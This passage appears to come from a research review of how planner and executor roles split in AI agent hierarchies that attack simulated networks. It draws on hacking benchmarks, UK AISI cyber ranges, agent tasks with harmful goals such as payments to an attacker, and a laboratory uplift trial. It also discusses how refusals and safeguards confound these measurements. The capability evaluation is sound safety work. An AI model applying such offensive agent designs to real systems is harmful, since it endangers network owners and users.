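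The planner still needs some minimum ability. Singer and colleagues also tried models that anyone can download and got no meaningful results. This matters for assessing the threat from an attacker who runs everything privately, because that attacker would have to use such models. However, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be good enough.

### Where does planning stop?

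Another experiment by Singer and colleagues makes it harder to say which view the result supports. They replaced the planner's five large tasks with 19 small actions. Software still carried out each action, so the planner did not have to write any commands. None of the ten models succeeded in any of the ten networks.

The same models could arrange large tasks but not small actions. Whether the obstacle was planning or execution depends on whether arranging small actions counts as planning or as part of executing a large task. The harness sets the boundary between the two roles, so an experiment that moves this boundary can change which role looks difficult without changing either model.

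The large tasks also contain decisions that the researchers made in advance, so, like the software in Gowda's scene editor, they do part of the planner's job as well as the executors'. The comparison of ten planners therefore applies to attackers who already have a good set of such programs. It does not measure how strong a model must be to design them.

In the three networks where the full system failed, the planner did not seem to account for the fact that a scan can give different results depending on where in the network it is run. A better executor would not have corrected this mistake. In other networks, the planner reached one target and stopped, even though it could have queried the software for routes to others.

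### Finding a flaw and using it

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tried to locate the difficulty by solving 30 web-hacking challenges themselves and comparing their solutions with the models' attempts. They compared an executor alone, an executor with an evaluator that checked each action, and an executor with both an evaluator and a planner. GPT-5 filled every role in these comparisons.

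Each of the three systems solved 19 challenges at least once in three attempts. Out of 90 attempts each, the lone executor succeeded in 45, the system with an evaluator in 50, and the system with both an evaluator and a planner in 53. The planner may have made success a little more reliable, but three more successes could easily be due to chance. Changing the model had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 working alone solved only nine challenges.

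The planner identified the flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the system failed to exploit four of those 23. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognising the flaw is the main bottleneck, but the margin appears small in the raw numbers. Perfect execution would have added four successes, while perfect recognition would have added about six if the system had still exploited the same share of the flaws it recognised.

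But three of the four execution failures happened because the challenges needed a web browser, which the system did not have. Its planner found the flaw in all three, so with a browser, finding the flaw might have been almost the only obstacle left. This is the best support for the planning view in these hacking studies.

This support is still specific to one division of labour. A separate component explored each website before the planner wrote its plan, and finding a flaw may depend on good exploration. In D-CIPHER, the executors did much of the exploring. The same failure to notice something could therefore count against the planner in one system and the executor in the other.

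*Co-RedTeam* (2026) reports another experiment that removes parts of a hacking system. On Cybench, a different set of challenges, the system's success rate fell from 59.1% to 17.5% when it no longer received the results of its actions. Any model would struggle to attack a computer without seeing what its commands did, so the drop doesn't show which role needs the stronger model.

### Attacks that stop at different stages

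Two studies from 2026 divide an attack into stages and record where it stops. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of agent. In one, the planner and executor were both language models with no extra training for the task. In the other, both were small programs trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards useful actions.

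The agents attacked three simulated networks protected by automated defenders. One was CAGE-4, a compact company network. The other two ran in the Cyberwheel simulator and had 100 and 1,010 computers. Each of the six agents made 200 attempts on each network, for a total of 3,600 episodes.

Every configuration broke into at least one computer in every episode. They differed in how often they went on to gain full control of a computer and then disrupt it. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent gained full control, followed by the percentage in which it caused disruption. The learned agents used three schedules for making new plans, and the table gives results for the most successful one for each network.

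| Planner and executor | CAGE-4 | Cyberwheel, 100 computers | Cyberwheel, 1,010 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in both | 81.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 81.0 | 3.5 / 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b planner, gpt-oss-20b executor | 100.0 / 2.0 | 55.0 / 33.5 | 44.5 / 19.5 |
| Foundation-Sec (8 billion parameters) in both | 96.0 / 18.0 | 85.0 / 50.5 | 91.0 / 55.0 |
| DeepHat (7 billion parameters) in both | 20.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

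The learned agents won easily in the two smaller networks but failed completely in the largest, where the security-trained language model Foundation-Sec caused disruption in more than half of its episodes. An evaluator who tested only a smaller network could have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who tested only the largest.

The pairing view predicts a reversal between partners, whereas this reversal is between networks. Shaikh and colleagues did not vary strength on a common scale, and their agents differed in how they had learned. The learned agents had practised attacking, while the language models relied on knowledge from their general or security training. Practice apparently did not teach the learned agents to gain full control in the largest network, although the language models' results show that it was possible.

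### A failing stage is not a failing role

In CAGE-4, the gpt-oss agent always gained full control of a computer but almost never disrupted one. This shows where the attack stopped, but not whether the planner or the executor was responsible. The planner may never have instructed the executor to disrupt the computer, or the executor may have received that instruction and taken a different action.

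A simple model makes the ambiguity clear. Let q be the chance that the planner asks for the right subtask and r the chance that the executor completes it when asked:

chance of passing the stage = q × r

If agents pass a stage 20% of the time, the planner could always be right and the executor succeed 20% of the time, the executor could be perfect and the planner right 20% of the time, or both could succeed about 45% of the time. Real agents can retry, so their stages are more complicated than this, but recording more stages does not remove the ambiguity, because each stage has its own q and r.

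Changing both roles together does not separate their effects either. Shaikh and colleagues report results for reinforcement learning in both roles and for language models in both roles, but not for either mixed pairing. As the formulas for the grid showed, comparing the roles requires both mixed pairings. Some of the same researchers had earlier combined a language-model planner with a learned executor in CAGE-4, but that was a separate experiment, so its result doesn't complete this grid.

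They did run one test that separates the roles, scrambling the planner's instructions to the learned executor in CAGE-4. The executor took each action exactly as many times as before. It had evidently learned to ignore the planner, so that agent's success came entirely from its executor, which is the reverse of a bypass. The stage results did not show this. Scrambling the plan takes little effort, and other researchers could use it to check whether a planner contributes anything before they measure how strong it has to be.

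### An expert's plan that did not settle the question

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) varied who divided up the task. Canada's National Research Council carried out the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, using two scenarios in which an agent has to move through a simulated company network. In the first condition, a human expert supplied the list of subtasks. In the second, the model received the goal and wrote its own list. In the third, it also had to find out what was on the network.

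The researchers took the best run from each available combination of model, scenario and condition. Five language models then read the record of each run and judged what had mainly held the agent back. The table shows the most common judgement for each of four acting models, leaving out one run with an incomplete panel of judges. "Recovery" means that the agent had useful evidence of a failure but didn't change its approach.

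| Scenario | Expert's subtasks | Model's own subtasks | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Execution for three, one tie between execution and planning | Planning for all four | Planning for two, recovery for one, one tie between planning and the harness |
| 2 | Planning for two, recovery for one, one tie between them | Execution for three, one tie between execution and planning | Planning for all three |

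In the first two conditions of scenario 1, the remaining problems were in execution when an expert did the planning, but planning became the problem when the model did it. Scenario 2 showed the opposite pattern, with the judges blaming planning most often when the expert had supplied the subtasks.

A list of subtasks is not a complete plan, because the agent still has to decide how to carry out each one and check that it has what it needs. Even with the expert's list, no agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks in scenario 2. An oracle plan can be incomplete in the same way.

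The diagnoses are also uncertain. At least four judges agreed on a diagnosis in only 12 of the 23 complete panels for these four models, and no human experts checked their judgements. Best runs can't show how often a model fails. Lohrasbi and colleagues present the results as diagnoses and do not claim to have shown causes.

A more basic obstacle to using this study as evidence about roles is that the same model wrote both the plans and the commands. The component called the executor was software that ran the commands. The judges were therefore sorting one model's mistakes into two kinds. Finding out whether a weaker model could write the commands would still require testing one in that role.

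The harness may also have been at fault. It was identified as a contributor to the problems in 72% to 100% of the judgements, depending on the condition, for example because it accepted the creation of a file as proof that a subtask had succeeded. An agent that moves on after a false success may not fail until two stages later.

### Single models on the UK's cyber ranges

The most capable systems in recent hacking tests are single models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in one range, The Last Ones, and finished the whole range in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI later reported that a newer version of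 the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to the target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

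These results supersede the older finding that language models could not carry out long attacks without specialised programs. A single frontier model can now both plan and execute a long attack in a simulation, although AISI's scores aren't comparable with those in the Incalmo study, which used different networks. The conditions were favourable because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in setting it up gave the models an easier start than intended.

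AISI tested one model at a time, so the results cannot show which role in a hierarchy would need Astra. Someone with unrestricted access to Astra would not need a hierarchy for this range. The question matters for people with limited access, who might want to use Astra for a few planning decisions and a weaker model for the rest, or the weaker model to plan and Astra to execute. Sol's failures suggest that a hierarchy with Sol in both roles would probably fail too, unless dividing the work helped, but they do not show how either mixed pairing would perform.

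Zero Energy also raises a problem for experiments with oracle plans. The builders of a range with a planted route can write down the correct steps, but AISI had no such route here. The Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools as they went. On such a task, the results of execution keep changing the plan, and a weak executor could mislead a strong planner by missing or misreporting a clue. This makes a large interaction between the roles plausible on the hardest hacking tasks, but these runs did not test for one.

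### Model advice and human hands

Biology and chemistry involve physical work, so the executor in a case of misuse may be a person. In a randomised trial from 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Some could ask AI models from mid-2025 for advice, and the others had only the internet. The series was completed by 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without.

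If the two groups were about the same size, that means four people against five. The margin of error on the difference would be more than seven percentage points, so the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate. The trial found no evidence that the models made the whole series much easier for novices, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

The novices failed at the bench despite having a knowledgeable adviser, but this could reflect poor planning as well as poor execution, so it isn't clear support for the execution view. The models may have given poor advice, or the novices may have asked the wrong questions or ignored good answers. The participants did the manual work, but they also kept part of the planner's role because they decided what to ask and what to do next.

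The trial varied the advice participants received but not their laboratory skill. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would have to give the same two kinds of help to experienced laboratory workers, or give novices an oracle plan in the form of step-by-step guidance from a human expert. Such experiments should use harmless materials and procedures. The trial also can't show what newer models would add, or how a model would perform if laboratory robots carried out its instructions.

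### A harmful task that weak models can already do

Results on PEAR's ordinary office tasks gave some support to the planning view. PEAR also has 40 tasks with a harmful goal, such as deleting a user's calendar events or setting up a recurring payment to an attacker. Dong and colleagues gave these requests directly to three pairings of GPT models and repeated each task five times.

| Planner | Executor | Harmful tasks completed |
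|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | 85.0% |

The weakest pairing did best, though all the differences are small enough to be chance. These harmful tasks usually need only a few calls to tools that the harness supplies. The result applies to other tasks of that kind, but it doesn't show whether a weak model is enough in either role for a task that would be difficult for a strong one.

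The scores also mix ability with compliance, because a system can fail either when it cannot do the task or when one of its models refuses. If every failure in the table were a refusal, all three pairings would be fully capable, and their scores would differ only in how often they agreed to help. Dong and colleagues suggest that stronger systems may complete more harmful tasks because they follow instructions better, which would be a difference in compliance.

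With Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, a stronger planner raised the score from 83.5% to 93.0%. Making the executor stronger as well lowered it to 87.0%. Without a record of refusals, nobody can tell whether the stronger executor was worse at the tasks or refused more of them.

In another set of PEAR tasks, the attacker tries to make the system waste time and computing power. The attacks scored 100% against all three GPT pairings. A timeout or too many retries counts as a success for the attacker, so the attacks can get a perfect score against a system that gets stuck because it is incompetent.

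### What a usable proxy needs

A proxy for this kind of experiment needs room for scores to rise, but it can't be so hard that most pairings fail. The New York University challenges were too hard for several of D-CIPHER's models, which solved 3% or less of them. Some newer tests are too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking problems.

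Whether a proxy has headroom depends on the models. Zero Energy could work well for a grid of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, because one always fails and the other always succeeds, and the mixed pairings could land anywhere in between. It would be useless for comparing the two Astra models by success rate. Tests can also go out of date quickly. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Researchers should therefore choose the models first and then a test that suits them.

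Scores for subtasks show progress that a pass-or-fail result hides. In April, Mythos Preview failed most of its attempts on The Last Ones but completed more than two thirds of the steps on average. Counting steps gives an easy scan the same weight as a difficult break-in, so researchers should publish the success rate for each step. On a range with no planted route, they can score milestones that any successful attack has to reach.

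To connect those scores with the roles, the experimenters also need a record of the planner's instructions and the executor's actions and reports. Software should check the state of the simulated network after each subtask. In the Canadian study, the acting model also served as the validator that decided whether a subtask had succeeded, and a separate model rated it less cautious when declaring success than when declaring failure. If the models in each pairing in a grid grade their own subtasks, changing a model also changes the grading.

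The ability score should exclude refusals. Suppose a strong planner refuses 30% of tasks and succeeds at 90% of the rest. If refusals count as failures, it scores 63%, which is lower than the score of a weaker planner that accepts every task and succeeds at 70%.

Refusals can also bias the comparison between planner and executor. A cautious strong model will tend to refuse more often as planner, where it sees the whole harmful goal, than as executor, so the grid results will understate how much planning ability matters. Refusals can also remove the strongest models from an experiment. Singer and colleagues could not test GPT-5 because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks. In the Canadian study, the incomplete panel lacked a judgement because a provider's filter had stopped one of the judges.

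AISI avoids much of this by testing models with their safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. Researchers without that access can use stand-in tasks that have the same structure but give models no reason to refuse. They should report any remaining refusals separately for the planner and the executor, and exclude each refused task from every cell, as with bypassed tasks.
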